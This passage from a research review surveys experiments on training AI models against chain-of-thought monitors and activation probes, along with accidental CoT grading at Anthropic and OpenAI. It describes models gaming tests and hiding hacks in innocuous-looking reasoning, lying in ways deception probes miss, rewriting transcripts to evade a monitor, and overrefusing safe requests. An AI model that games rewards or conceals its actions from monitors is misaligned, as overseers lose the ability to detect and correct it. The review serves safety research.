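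The models were trained on three kinds of question, then tested on the fourth and on medical questions in which the user held a false and dangerous belief. They kept choosing the answer the leak favoured, and the monitor flagged almost none of their reasoning. This happened even when the penalty had applied only to the summary. In one medical example, the model wrote as if it were unsure about basic first aid for burns, then chose the essential oils the user preferred.

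These results show that transfer can happen, but they give little indication of how often it would. The published curves come from the clearest of four runs. When the researchers wrote the leak into ordinary prose instead of setting it apart with tags, transfer in Qwen3-8B was weaker and appeared for only two of the four held-out tasks. Training also rewarded the misbehaviour directly, the models had no honest way to score well, and they didn't need to reason in writing to use the leak.

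Coded reasoning can spread in a similar way. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (2025) reports that models can learn to encode their reasoning when a monitor grades it during training, and that the encoding generalizes. Unlike a code that an attacker devises, this encoding can appear in tasks that no monitor graded.

### Obfuscation without a monitor, and a reward that counters it

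A chain of thought can also become uninformative when nobody penalizes anything. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, trained models with 7 billion parameters on three tasks with loopholes:

- In a coding task, the reward came from two tests that the model could see, while a third, hidden test showed whether the solution was general.
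- In a set of hard maths problems, the checker accepted any negative number as well as the correct answer.
- In a translation task, the model turned theorems into the proof language Lean, and the checker tested only whether the result compiled.

The monitor was another 7-billion-parameter model, which read the prompt and the reasoning. On the maths and Lean tasks, the monitor's accuracy dropped sharply even when its verdict was not part of the reward. The models wrote what looked like genuine working and then gave an output that used the loophole. Adding the verdict to the reward slowed the growth of hacking but reduced the monitor's accuracy further. On the coding task with the monitor in the reward, hacking fell for about the first 400 of 1,500 steps and then returned in a form that the monitor missed. The same sequence occurred in OpenAI's experiment, which used a different model and monitor.

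The researchers had made the hacks easier to find by fine-tuning on examples for the coding task and putting hints in the prompt for the maths task. This affects how soon hacking appears, but doesn't obviously explain why the reasoning stopped mentioning the hacks.

Anwar and colleagues explain the problem with mutual information, which measures how much one thing tells you about another. They prove that reading the reasoning can raise an ideal monitor's accuracy, compared with reading only the prompt, by at most

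√(2 × I)

where I is the mutual information, in nats, between the reasoning and the property the monitor looks for, given the prompt. If I is 0.005 nats, for example, the reasoning can add at most 10 percentage points. A monitor therefore needs the reasoning to carry information about the output, although that isn't sufficient, since the information may concern something other than the hack.

Their remedy is to reward that information directly. For each prompt, the model writes 16 pairs of reasoning and output. The bonus for one pair is the logarithm of the output's probability given its own reasoning, minus the logarithm of its average probability over all 16 pieces of reasoning. They then divide this difference by the output's length. Suppose an output has probability 0.8 given its own reasoning and 0.2 on average. The bonus before that division is log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4 nats. If the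 reasoning has nothing to do with the output, the two probabilities are the same and the bonus is zero.

With this bonus added and the monitor still in the reward, the model unlearned hacking on the coding task and never started hacking on the maths task. On the Lean task, the bonus reduced hacking but didn't eliminate it. Although the bonus doesn't require labels for what counts as a hack, the monitor ended up about as accurate on coding and maths as it did under a rival method that rewarded the model whenever the monitor's verdict matched the true label.

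A secondary result shows that coverage scores can be a misleading measure of monitorability. On the maths task, a judge model rated coverage at 2.1 out of 4 after training on the task reward alone and at 3.3 after training with the monitor as well, even though the monitor did worse in the second case. The judge presumably gave credit for working that looked complete, so high coverage scores are weak evidence that the working produced the answer.

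Models may be able to game the bonus, most simply by copying the answer into their reasoning. Anwar and colleagues trained a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, with prompts that explained what the bonus rewarded. A judge found explicit attempts to game it in only about 1% of cases, and Anwar and colleagues conclude that current models don't seem to do so. But under one of the prompts, the share of chains of thought that contained the answer at least twice rose from 4% to 55%, so this conclusion looks slightly optimistic.

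In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, the same group (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) then tried to repair a model that had already learned to obfuscate. They started from a version of Qwen2.5-7B that hacked the coding task 86.3% of the time, while the monitor caught 1.4% of the hacks. They trained it on a version of the information bonus, with a limit on how far its outputs could shift for a given piece of reasoning. The limit discourages the model from giving old phrases new private meanings. After training, the model hacked 26.6% of the time, and the monitor caught 37.4% of the hacks and wrongly flagged 3.9% of honest answers. Hacks the monitor missed therefore fell from about 85% of answers to about 17%. Without the limit, the monitor caught 54.5% of the hacks but also flagged 20.1% of honest answers.

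So obfuscation learned in training is at least partly reversible in a small model on one task. The paper proposes making the repair a routine stage of training. Otherwise, a developer would have to suspect obfuscation before deciding to carry out the repair.

### Monitors that reduced reward hacking

Wong and colleagues offer the most detailed evidence that a better-designed monitor can help. Their monitor had no chain of thought to read, so it had to judge the answer itself. This removes the easiest form of evasion, because a model must include a hack in its answer to earn the reward for it.

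A simple penalty from a language model judge still didn't work well. In the coding task, most of the ten runs ended in reward hacking. The researchers then varied the judge and how they applied it.

Four judges had similar accuracy on a fixed set of examples before training, but the more capable ones lost less accuracy as training went on. Accuracy on the fixed set therefore predicted little about how a judge would do in training. Models trained against GLM 5.1, the strongest judge, solved 19.4% of test problems, compared with 12.7% for models trained against Qwen3 235B. Letting the judge reason before its verdict helped Qwen3 235B but hurt GLM 5.1.

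Light or infrequent penalties did not stop hacking, and the model learned the hack without needing to evade the monitor. Heavier penalties suppressed hacking more often. But at the heaviest setting, where the penalty grew with a probe's score, 40% of runs ended up giving only wrong answers that kept the score low. Screening, which drops flagged answers from training, did not help with judges. With probes, it prevented representation evasion (the shift in activations) but not semantic evasion.

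Lowering the threshold seems to be one of the more useful changes. In a smaller pilot for the same project, with three runs per arm, a judge with only about 50% accuracy on hacks during training still gave some protection, apparently because it caught 85–95% of them, but its many false positives hurt learning.

Wong and colleagues applied these lessons to two new tasks. In the first, the model answered medical questions in which the patient suggested a diagnosis that was wrong half the time. The model earned a reward of 1.0 for matching a physician's answer and 0.5 for agreeing with a wrong suggestion. In the second, it wrote short biographies and was rewarded for the number of facts, their accuracy and the overall quality. It could exploit this reward by adding invented facts. The improved set-up used a lower threshold and easier problems, along with a stronger judge or, for probes, screening.

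| Task | Monitor | Simple penalty | Change in hacking rate with the improved set-up, compared with no monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical chat | Judge | Some reduction | Down 23.2 points, with no loss of performance |
| Medical chat | Probe | No reduction | Down 22.4 points, with performance down 1.2 points |
| Biographies | Judge | No reduction | Down 86.2 points |
| Biographies | Probe | No reduction | Down 9 points |

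The hacking rates come from the tasks' own labels, not the monitor, so these falls can't be hacking that the monitor missed. In the medical task, both improved monitors reduced hacking to the level of a model trained without the loophole. The probe did badly on biographies because it caught only about 30% of the hacks that emerged in training, compared with 68% on the data used to build it.

Wong and colleagues' claims have become more modest over time. Their conference abstract says that the improved monitors reduced reward hacking from 70–100% to 0%. The November 2026 version says that some interventions returned it to the level before training, but that none eliminated it without affecting performance.

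In three of the coding runs, the accuracy of the judge in the reward fell by 43%. The accuracy of three held-out judges, which had played no part in training, fell by 30–34% on the same runs. They had most of the same blind spots as the judge in the reward. Wong and colleagues think stronger judges or better prompts might have done better. A held-out detector that works differently, for instance by running hidden tests, would probably be safer than a second language model with the same prompt.

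### A rule for predicting the damage

In 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a rule to explain why training damages the chain of thought in some experiments and leaves it intact in others. They split the reward into a part that depends only on the output and a part that depends only on the reasoning text. They then ask whether text that scores well on the second part could also accurately describe the work needed to produce a good output.

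- If it couldn't, the two rewards are in conflict, and monitorability should fall. An example is a penalty for mentioning a hack when the hack is what earns the output reward.
- If it could, and the text reward has no other bearing on the work, the rewards are orthogonal and monitorability should stay the same. A model that has to reason in capital letters can still announce its hack in capital letters.
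- If text that scores well forces the model to do better work, the rewards are aligned. Rewarding sound steps in a derivation is an example, and it should help monitorability if anything.

The researchers tested the rule on two tasks: inserting backdoors into code and tracking a series of coin flips. Monitorability collapsed under the conflicting rewards and stayed high under the others. Conflicting rewards were also harder to optimize, which may be why some earlier studies looked for obfuscation and didn't find it.

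Applied to the experiments above, the rule has a mixed record:

| Experiment | Reward on the reasoning text | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's coding agent | Penalty for reasoning about cheating | Damage, where cheating is the way to pass | Less cheating at first, then hidden cheating |
| Questions with leaked answers | Penalty for revealing the leak | Damage | Obfuscation, including on new tasks |
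| Script and hint tasks | None, since the penalty is on the output | No damage | Reasoning mentions the script or hint less |
| Maths and Lean tasks, task reward only | None | No damage | Monitor accuracy drops sharply |

The rule gets the first two right, but the coding agent shows that conflict can vary between problems within the same task. When the agent can solve a problem, an honest solution gets the full output reward and the agent can describe it openly, so there is no conflict. When it can't, cheating is the only way to get that reward. The same penalty can therefore encourage honesty on easy problems and concealment on hard ones. This would fit the early gain in OpenAI's run, and it fits Wong and colleagues' finding that easier problems reduce hacking, with or without a monitor.

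In the last two rows, the chain of thought deteriorated although nothing graded it. The rule could cover the script and hint tasks if spillover counted as a hidden reward on the text, but it would predict the deterioration only if a developer knew about the spillover in advance. The maths task probably falls outside the rule's scope, because the rule is mainly meant for cases where the model does important reasoning in its chain of thought, and writing down a negative number requires no reasoning. The rule is therefore useful for spotting dangerous rewards, but a reward it doesn't flag could still be dangerous.

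### What models can hide on request

All of these experiments changed the model's weights. By comparison, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* tests how far fixed models can reshape their reasoning when asked to. The researchers gave 13 reasoning models more than 13,000 tasks, each combining a problem from an established benchmark with an instruction about the chain of thought, such as to avoid certain keywords or write only in lowercase.

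The models complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Their reasoning often included a statement that they were breaking the instruction, followed by further violations. Larger open-weight models complied somewhat more often, while longer reasoning reduced compliance. During reinforcement learning on maths, the score of one small model, a version of OLMo-3-7B, fell more than tenfold.

Telling the models that someone was monitoring them raised the scores slightly. OpenAI also used software to find prompts that raised compliance, but the gains carried over poorly to new kinds of instruction.

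Training affects a model's reasoning much more than instructions do. Reinforcement learning cut the recall of OpenAI's monitor from almost perfect to almost zero, and Drori and colleagues made a keyword rarer in the reasoning while penalizing it only in the output. The comparison is rough, since leaving out a plan to cheat may be easier than avoiding a word that the problem calls for. Still, training may change reasoning that a model can't control on request, and OpenAI makes the same point about direct pressure on the chain of thought. Testing control on request gives better evidence about a model that might decide to hide its reasoning from a monitor during deployment, though this evidence is also indirect because following an instruction about style is only a proxy for concealing a goal.

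### Whether to train on the monitor at all

Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, argues that developers should train only on the final output and use every method of looking at how the model got there only for detection. Once they train on such a method, the misbehaviour that remains is what that method can't detect, and they have lost their means of finding it. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's result as showing that remarkably little training pressure is enough to cause this.

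The rule is hard to follow strictly, since Mowshowitz counts any use of the monitor's findings that affects this model or a later one as breaking it. OpenAI repaired training tasks when its monitor flagged a hack. Hacks that the monitor missed kept earning reward, which might slowly favour hidden ones. Baker and colleagues raised this possibility themselves and had found no evidence of it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) lists the same indirect pressure among the ways that monitorability could erode.

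A softer version of the rule has become something like an industry norm. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) advises developers, all else equal, to prefer not to train chains of thought to "look nice". OpenAI has committed to putting no direct optimization pressure on the reasoning of its frontier models, though it accidentally exposed that reasoning to some of its graders. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses this episode.

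*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* takes the opposing view and tentatively favours training on some proxies, provided they are strong and varied. It argues that developers already train on proxies all the time. Rewarding outputs that look good to a judge also rewards bad behaviour that looks good, yet the essay considers the resulting models fairly well aligned. It quotes Neel Nanda, who sees no fundamental reason to allow pressure on behaviour but forbid it on the model's internals. He thinks the answer depends on facts that researchers don't yet have. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026) supplies some of these facts for detectors that read activations.

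John Wentworth, an alignment researcher also quoted there, agrees that the two cases are alike but concludes that training on how outputs look is also a mistake. *When should we train against a scheming monitor* treats the question as a trade-off. Training on a detector may improve the model's behaviour in general, but it may also select for a model whose scheming is harder to detect, and the decision depends on which effect is larger.

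The experiments don't fully support either side. The strict rule doesn't guarantee informative reasoning, because spillover can make reasoning uninformative even when a developer trains only on outputs. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic makes the related point that a sufficiently capable deceptive model could leave its deception out of its chain of thought even if nobody had trained on that text. But light pressure did help in OpenAI's early training and in the first 400 steps of Anwar and colleagues' coding task, and Wong and colleagues' better judges reduced hacking by a lot.

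Much of the disagreement depends on whether the developer can measure misbehaviour without the monitor. All of the successes come from experiments with such a measure, which is how the researchers knew they had succeeded. If the measure is reliable and easy to run, the developer could put it in the reward and would hardly need the monitor. The strict rule seems right for developers with no measure at all, because they can't tell the early gain from the later concealment. The case for light penalties is strongest in between, where a developer can check an answer properly but doing so for every sample would take too much work. The developer could then penalize what the monitor flags, check a random sample by hand, and stop when the monitor's results begin to differ from the hand checks.

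## Experiments that train models against detectors reading their activations

Most of the text monitors above failed because the models stopped writing down what the monitors looked for. Probes seemed to avoid this problem. A model can leave a plan to cheat out of its reasoning, but if it uses the plan, some trace should remain in its activations, which it doesn't choose the way it chooses words. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) gives honesty as the motivating case, because text alone rarely shows whether an answer is sincere, whereas probes can detect lies very accurately. Training with a probe-based penalty might therefore reward a model for how it reached an answer as well as for the answer. However, the probe may stop working once a model is trained against it.

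### Building a deception probe and adding it to the reward

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, built a fairly typical deception probe. They started with pairs of answers to the same question, one truthful and one that contradicts information in the prompt. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the assistant either admits this to the company's finance chief or denies that anything happened. They ran the answers through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, and recorded the activations h at the middle layer on the last token. They then fitted a logistic regression:

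score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Here w holds one weight per activation and b is a constant. Fitting adjusts both so that lies score near 1 and truthful answers score near 0. The probe caught about 91% of lies with the threshold set for a 1% false positive rate, and about 68% with it set for 0.1%.

As with a text monitor, the simplest way to train a model against a probe is to subtract the probe's score, multiplied by a penalty weight λ, from the task reward.

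### The Obfuscation Atlas

The central experiment of this kind is *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque et al.), which FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, ran and presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. Earlier work had used more artificial settings. For example, *RL-Obfuscation* (Gupta and Jenner, 2025) rewarded models directly for harmful answers that a probe missed, and the models learned to evade some kinds of probe but not others. *The Obfuscation Atlas* tested whether obfuscation would also appear when the reward was for an ordinary task with a loophole.

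Their task was to write code that passes tests. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (Zhou and Tao, 2026) adapts the same environment and describes it in detail. Each short Python problem comes with one test the model can see, and the reward depends on passing it. The other tests are hidden and are used only to measure what the model has learned. A model can hardcode the visible test by writing the expected result into the program instead of solving the problem. When Zhou and Tao trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with no monitor in the reward, 98% of its final answers passed the visible test and failed a hidden one.

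Taufeeque and colleagues trained models with a deception probe in the reward, varying the strength of both the probe penalty and KL regularization, which penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point. They sort the results into three outcomes.

| Outcome | What the model does | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Solves the problem without hardcoding | With high enough KL regularization and a high enough probe penalty |
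| Obfuscated activations | Hardcodes the result, while its activations change so that the probe no longer fires | With or without a probe penalty |
| Obfuscated policy | Hardcodes the result and writes text that the probe misses, usually with a justification for the hack | With a probe penalty, outside the honest range |

The two kinds of obfuscation are close to what Wong and colleagues call representation evasion and semantic evasion. Zhou and Tao report that hacking and probe evasion were common in the part of the sweep with a KL coefficient of 0.0001. In the conference version of the abstract, Taufeeque and colleagues write that high settings "reliably" produce honest models. They make a slightly weaker claim on FAR.AI's page, where they write that high settings "can" do so.

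The reweighting picture suggests why honesty would need both settings, though this is an inference that the experiment didn't measure. The probe penalty lowers the reward for hacks that the probe catches, but not for hacks that it misses. Those are probably rare at the start, and KL regularization helps to keep them rare. In the exp(β × reward) rule given earlier, β is 1/k for a KL coefficient of k. Suppose a hack that the probe misses gets a reward 1 higher than an honest answer but starts out 1,000 times rarer. If k is 0.2, the hack ends up about a seventh as common as the honest answer. If k is 0.1, it ends up about 22 times as common. If k is 0.0001, regularization offers practically no protection.

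Zhou and Tao's own attempt to use a probe shows that a low score by itself is weak evidence that a model isn't hacking. They had tested the probe at the end of the model's code, but during training they read it a little later, after adding a short exchange in which the model confirms that it answered truthfully. At that position the score was about one in a billion from the first recorded step, yet all three runs ended with hacks in 95–97% of answers. The probe never gave a usable signal, so these runs don't show what happens when a model is trained against a working one. As in OpenAI's experiment, only a measure independent of the monitor revealed the hacking, in this case the hidden tests.

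### Why the penalty mainly changes the text

In the Atlas, Taufeeque and colleagues found that activations drifted away from what the probe detects during reinforcement learning, whether or not the probe was in the reward. The probe penalty encouraged only the obfuscated policy. They also give a theoretical argument that policy gradient methods, the usual family of reinforcement learning algorithms for language models, should behave this way.

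The calculus is short, and Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, set it out. A probe's score on an answer depends on the text and on the weights that turn the text into activations. The gradient of the average penalty therefore has two terms:

λ × E[score × ∇ log π(answer)] + λ × E[∇ score]

where E is an average over sampled answers and π(answer) is the probability that the model writes that answer. Moving against the first term makes high-scoring answers rarer. Moving against the second changes the activations so that the same answer gets a lower score. Ordinary reinforcement learning treats the score as a plain number, like any other reward, and so it uses only the first term. It has no direct push towards hiding the same text from the probe. The activations can still move, because every update changes the weights that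 produce them, but that movement is a side effect.

Fel and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire, tested training with and without the second term. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on a puzzle that required combining given numbers to reach a target. A file contained the target, and the prompt told the model not to open it. The model could also earn full reward honestly, because the target was always the lowest number in a range given in the prompt. With no penalty, the model went from opening the file about 15% of the time to every time within ten updates. Subtracting a probe's score nearly eliminated this, and honest solutions rose to 96–98%. A penalty based on a random direction in the activations had no such effect.

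A similar comparison on harmful answers used Mistral-7B-Instruct and a version of Llama 3 8B without its refusal training. The method that lets gradients pass through the probe came from *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026). The table gives balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) for the puzzle and AUROC for harmful answers. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a random harmful answer above a random harmless one. For both measures, 0.5 is no better than guessing.

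| Task | Original probe before training | Original probe after training, score used as a number | Original probe after training, gradients through the probe | New probe after training with gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden file | 0.98 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.57 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Harmful answers | 0.87 | 0.84–0.86 | 0.58–0.64 | 0.84–0.86 |

This fits the two-term account well. Letting gradients through made the original probe unreliable, but a new linear probe could still find the information. After 400 updates with gradients on Mistral, the original probe's AUROC had fallen to 0.30, meaning it usually ranked harmful answers below safe ones, while new probes still scored 0.83 or more. The harmfulness results come from one run per setting.

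These accuracy figures come from running a fixed set of texts through the trained model, so they measure whether the activations moved and can't show whether the model had learned to write new text that the probe misses. Fel and colleagues also tried scoring answers with a frozen copy of the starting model. The activations for a given text can't change in that copy, so the trained models could lower their harm scores only by changing what they wrote. Harmful answers nearly disappeared, but the models refused 14–20% of safe requests in one standard test. With longer training, their answers became moralizing passages or repeated refusals, which got low harm scores but weren't useful.

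Wehner and Fritz saw a similar contrast in a small experiment on toxic comments, with one run per method on a 1-billion-parameter model. The probe's AUROC after training was 0.977 when the probe only chose which of several answers the model should prefer. When gradients passed through the probe during ordinary fine-tuning, its AUROC ended between 0.942 and 0.958, slightly below the 0.974 after fine-tuning with no probe penalty.

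In Wong and colleagues' coding experiment, dropping flagged answers from the training data prevented the shift in activations. If the shift were purely a side effect of reinforcement learning, it isn't obvious why it would depend on how the probe's verdict was used. Perhaps dropping the flagged hacks left less hacking to learn, and so less of a shift, but nobody seems to have tested this.

### Lie detectors in preference training

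Cundy and Gleave's experiment came a year before the Atlas, and its detector influenced the model less directly. They imagined a company with two kinds of labeller. Cheap labellers prefer lies that they don't notice, while expensive labellers recognize and reject lies. The company trains a probe on a few expensive labels, then uses it to decide which answers the expensive labellers should check. In the simulation, a truthful answer was worth 1, a lie that the probe missed was worth 2, and a lie that it caught was worth −1.

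The probe read only the original model's activations on a fixed dataset of about 65,000 examples. It affected training only through the labels, so the model could evade the probe by choosing its words but not by shifting its activations. The Atlas calls this form of obfuscation an obfuscated policy.

The reward values allow a rough check on how much evasion the models learned. Suppose the probe catches a share t of lies and the model can't tell which ones. A lie is then worth on average

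−1 × t + 2 × (1 − t) = 2 − 3t

A model that lies blindly gets a lower average reward than the 1 it would get for honesty once the detector catches more than a third of lies. Cundy and Gleave trained a model with a probe that caught 57% of the lies in the dataset, so the reward for lying blindly would have averaged only 0.29. But 93% of the trained model's answers were lies, so it had almost certainly learned which lies the probe misses.

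Three factors decided whether training ended in honesty or evasion:

- The probe's hit rate, meaning the share of lies it catches. Under reinforcement learning, the share of lies in the model's answers jumped to over 85% once the hit rate fell below roughly 70%. With a hit rate of 95%, only 8% of answers were lies, compared with 22% for the original Llama model before any of this training.
- Exploration. The reinforcement learning algorithm, GRPO, samples several answers to each question and favours those that score above the group's average, so the model gets direct feedback on which lies work. Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from fixed pairs of answers instead. It kept lies below 25% at realistic hit rates, and the rate rose gradually as the probe got worse, with no sudden jump.
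- KL regularization. With a hit rate of about 68%, a KL coefficient below 0.05 led to undetected lies in about 90% of answers, and lying fell towards zero as the coefficient rose. With a hit rate of about 91%, the coefficient mattered much less.

The first and third results match the Atlas, where honesty also needed strong regularization. The effect of exploration fits the argument that training can amplify only the behaviors it samples. These differences between training runs were measured, but the explanation for DPO is partly a guess because the two algorithms also differ in other ways.

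A stronger reward model made the problem worse. GRPO needs a reward model to score new answers, and Cundy and Gleave tried one that learned from the exact reward values instead of noisy preferences. Training then produced an honest model only when the probe's hit rate was above about 75%. The threshold was about 60% for the standard reward model in the same comparison. They expect more capable models to learn a detector's mistakes from fewer examples. However, the probes improved with model size too, from an AUROC of 0.981 on a model with 1 billion parameters to 0.995 on one with 70 billion. Lying showed no clear trend with size in training runs on models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

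A company could save money by treating everything the probe flags as a lie, with no expert check. In early results, this worked about as well as checking for hit rates up to 90%, but lying increased again above that, where false positives were common. Cundy and Gleave suggest that the false positives gave the reward model extra information about how the probe works.

The deceptive models' lies mostly scored just below the probe's threshold, but often well above truthful answers. A lower threshold could have caught many of these lies, but it would also have produced more false positives.

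These results come from one dataset with simulated labellers, and an answer counted as a lie only if it contradicted something in the prompt. The exact hit rates at which behaviour changed probably won't carry over to other tasks. Cundy and Gleave also doubt that developers of frontier reasoning models can use such strong KL regularization, since those developers have been steadily lowering their coefficients.

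### Probes on models that hide their reasoning

A probe might also be useful where a text monitor has already failed. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows*, another ICML 2026 paper, tests this with open models. The researchers first reproduced OpenAI's result in two environments, with a chain-of-thought monitor in the reward. One environment was based on the same collection of Python problems as the Atlas and could be solved honestly. The other, Largest Island, rewarded only hacking.

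The researchers then trained linear probes on the activations at the reasoning tokens. These probes kept high recall even after the model had learned to fool the text monitor, so the activations still contained information about the hack while the model wrote innocent-looking reasoning. Hacking also weakened the relationship between the activations during the reasoning and those during the answer.

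The paper concludes that activations are a more robust thing to monitor than the chain of thought under this kind of reward. That seems right for the situation tested, but the comparison is uneven because the reward included the text monitor and not the probes. The Atlas suggests that if the reward had included a probe instead, the model might have learned to write text that the probe misses. Recall alone also can't show how useful a probe would be as a guard, since a probe that flagged everything would have perfect recall.

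### Probes that were never in the reward

A company that guards a released model with a probe can avoid training against that probe. The results so far suggest that this helps, but that ordinary training can still break the probe.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, give an encouraging example. They trained a small model on logic puzzles that asked whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. Training rewarded an unproved "yes", so some runs ended with the model saying yes to nearly everything, including statements that didn't follow. On the easier puzzles, a linear probe fitted before this training could still read the correct answer from the activations. However, the probe never affected the reward, the experiment covered one narrow task, and the probe read only one token position.

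The Atlas provides the main counterexample. According to *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), the Atlas found that deception probes built on data from outside the coding task fell to an average AUROC of 0.376 across four models after reinforcement learning that never optimized against the probes. That is worse than guessing, though results varied a lot between models (standard deviation 0.261). Bottman and Oblomkov, also citing the Atlas, report that new probes fitted to the trained models could still separate hacked code from honest code if they were built on data from the coding task. New probes for deception in general did much worse.

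Drift may not fully explain such failures. *The Truth Was Never Gone* points out that researchers often fit truth probes on examples where the model is supposed to answer truthfully. The true answer there is always the answer the task calls for, so the probe could have learned to recognize either one. A probe that learned to recognize the answer the task calls for would seem to stop tracking the truth when a task calls for a false answer. A probe can therefore fail on a new kind of deception even if the model hasn't changed.

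Developers should probably retest a probe after every round of training, even if it was never in the reward, and fit a new one when accuracy drops. A probe kept out of the reward probably also faces less evasion through wording, because the reward doesn't favour text that the probe misses. But none of these experiments had people searching for prompts that get past a probe on a finished model, so how well a probe holds up in training is only indirect evidence of how well it will hold up against attackers.

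Fitting a new probe also requires labelled examples of the misbehaviour. The researchers had these because they had built the loopholes themselves. A developer who doesn't know which hack a model has learned would have to use more general examples of deception, and probes fitted to such examples did badly in the Atlas.

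## Reasoning graded by accident in commercial training runs

In the experiments so far, researchers deliberately included a monitor in the reward, mostly with small models. Anthropic and OpenAI have each accidentally done something similar with commercial models by letting the graders or code that set the reward see the model's chain of thought. A grader with this access may lower an answer's score because of what the reasoning reveals, which creates the same kind of training pressure. These accidents are the main public evidence on training pressure at commercial scale.

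### The incidents at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports that a technical error let reward code see the chain of thought in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes (an episode is one attempt at a training task). The error was confined to tasks that involved using a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and maths environments. In some cases the reward code included preference models, a kind of reward model. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

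Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists two earlier incidents. A separate error exposed the reasoning of Opus 4.6 in fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. The Claude Opus 4 incident seems to have come from confusion at Anthropic about whether it wanted to avoid training on the reasoning at all. By December 2025 the policy was clear enough for Anthropic (2025) to add a paragraph to the Claude Opus 4.5 system card saying it had continued not to train on the chain of thought. Both technical errors then affected the next model, Opus 4.6.

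Anthropic doesn't know how much the larger error changed its models' reasoning, but thinks it plausible that the error affected their ability to keep secrets. When researchers replaced Mythos Preview's reasoning on maths problems with a paraphrase, the model did just as well, so it probably wasn't using a private code there, though this test can't detect omissions. In SHADE-Arena, which gives a model a secret side task, the share of long chains of thought in which the model succeeded without giving itself away rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. It's hard to attribute this rise to the error, because Mythos Preview was much more capable than its predecessor, Opus 4.6, which had the same error.

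Training pressure on one model can also affect later models. Early in training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts written by earlier Claude models, which had learned from still earlier ones, going back to models that were trained with some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Fixing the reward code doesn't remove any habits a new model picks up from these transcripts.

Anthropic keeps its training monitors' verdicts out of the reward, and it tested how well a key part of this monitoring system withstands deliberate evasion. For about 90% of a set of realistic reward hacks, the monitor caught the hack often enough to raise a severe alert. Mythos Preview then rewrote transcripts of hacks that the monitor reliably caught. After a single rewrite, every hack still raised a severe alert. When the model could make up to 50 edits and read the monitor's explanations between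 rounds, about 40% of the hacks no longer did. Anthropic calls the 50-edit test unrealistically harsh because it doesn't train against this monitor. That reasoning holds only as long as the monitor's verdicts stay out of the reward, and information has already leaked into Anthropic's reward by mistake.

### The incident at OpenAI

OpenAI disclosed its own case in May 2026. According to Redwood Research, which reviewed a draft of the disclosure, the company had built a system to detect training on the chain of thought and used it to scan past runs. The scan found that some graders (language models whose scores feed into the reward) could read the reasoning of models in training. The affected grader scored 1.5% of trajectories (complete records of an attempt, including the reasoning) for GPT-5.4 Thinking. GPT-5.4 Instant was also affected.

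OpenAI then looked for damage, and its case that there was little rests on two main lines of evidence.

- Access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores. A grader that saw the reasoning agreed with one that didn't about as often as two graders without access agreed with each other when their prompts differed slightly.
- The models' monitorability score stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI also reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected. It did not rerun GPT-5.4 Thinking.

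How much the second line is worth depends on what the score measures.

### How OpenAI measures monitorability

Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, introduced the score in December 2025. To test a monitor, they needed cases where they could tell what a model had done without relying on its reasoning. They built three kinds of evaluation:

- Intervention evaluations change the prompt and check whether the model's behaviour changes. For example, the prompt might add that a Stanford professor chose answer D. If the model now picks D more often, a monitor should be able to find the professor's influence in the reasoning.
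- Process evaluations use problems with only a few known routes to the answer. One asks for the speed of a muon, a short-lived particle, and experts listed three ways to solve it, all using relativity. If the model gets the answer right, the monitor should find one of those three in its reasoning.
- Outcome-property evaluations use tasks where the result gives the behaviour away. If a coding task is impossible and the tests pass anyway, the model must have cheated.

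The score, called g-mean², is

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

G-mean² is the true positive rate, the share of real cases that the monitor flags, multiplied by the true negative rate, the share of other cases that it does not flag. A monitor that guesses by coin flip scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores 0. More familiar measures depend on how common the behaviour is, which makes it hard to compare models that misbehave at different rates. For example, if a monitor is right on 99% of cheats and 99% of honest answers, its F1 score, which combines the share of cheats caught with the share of flags that are correct, is 0.99 when half the answers are cheats but only 0.66 when 1% are. Its g-mean² is 0.98 in both cases.

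Intervention evaluations need an adjustment because a model might have picked the hinted answer anyway. Suppose it picks the hinted answer, D, 25% of the time without the hint and 85% of the time with it. The hint must then explain at least 60 of every 85 D answers, or 71%. Guan and colleagues give the monitor full credit for its true positive rate if it flags at least that share. The real share can be higher. If the model follows the hint 80% of the time and otherwise guesses among four options, the hint explains 94% of the D answers. A monitor that used to flag 94% of them could drop to 71% and still get full credit. Guan and colleagues recommend tasks where lucky matches are rare, which narrows this gap.

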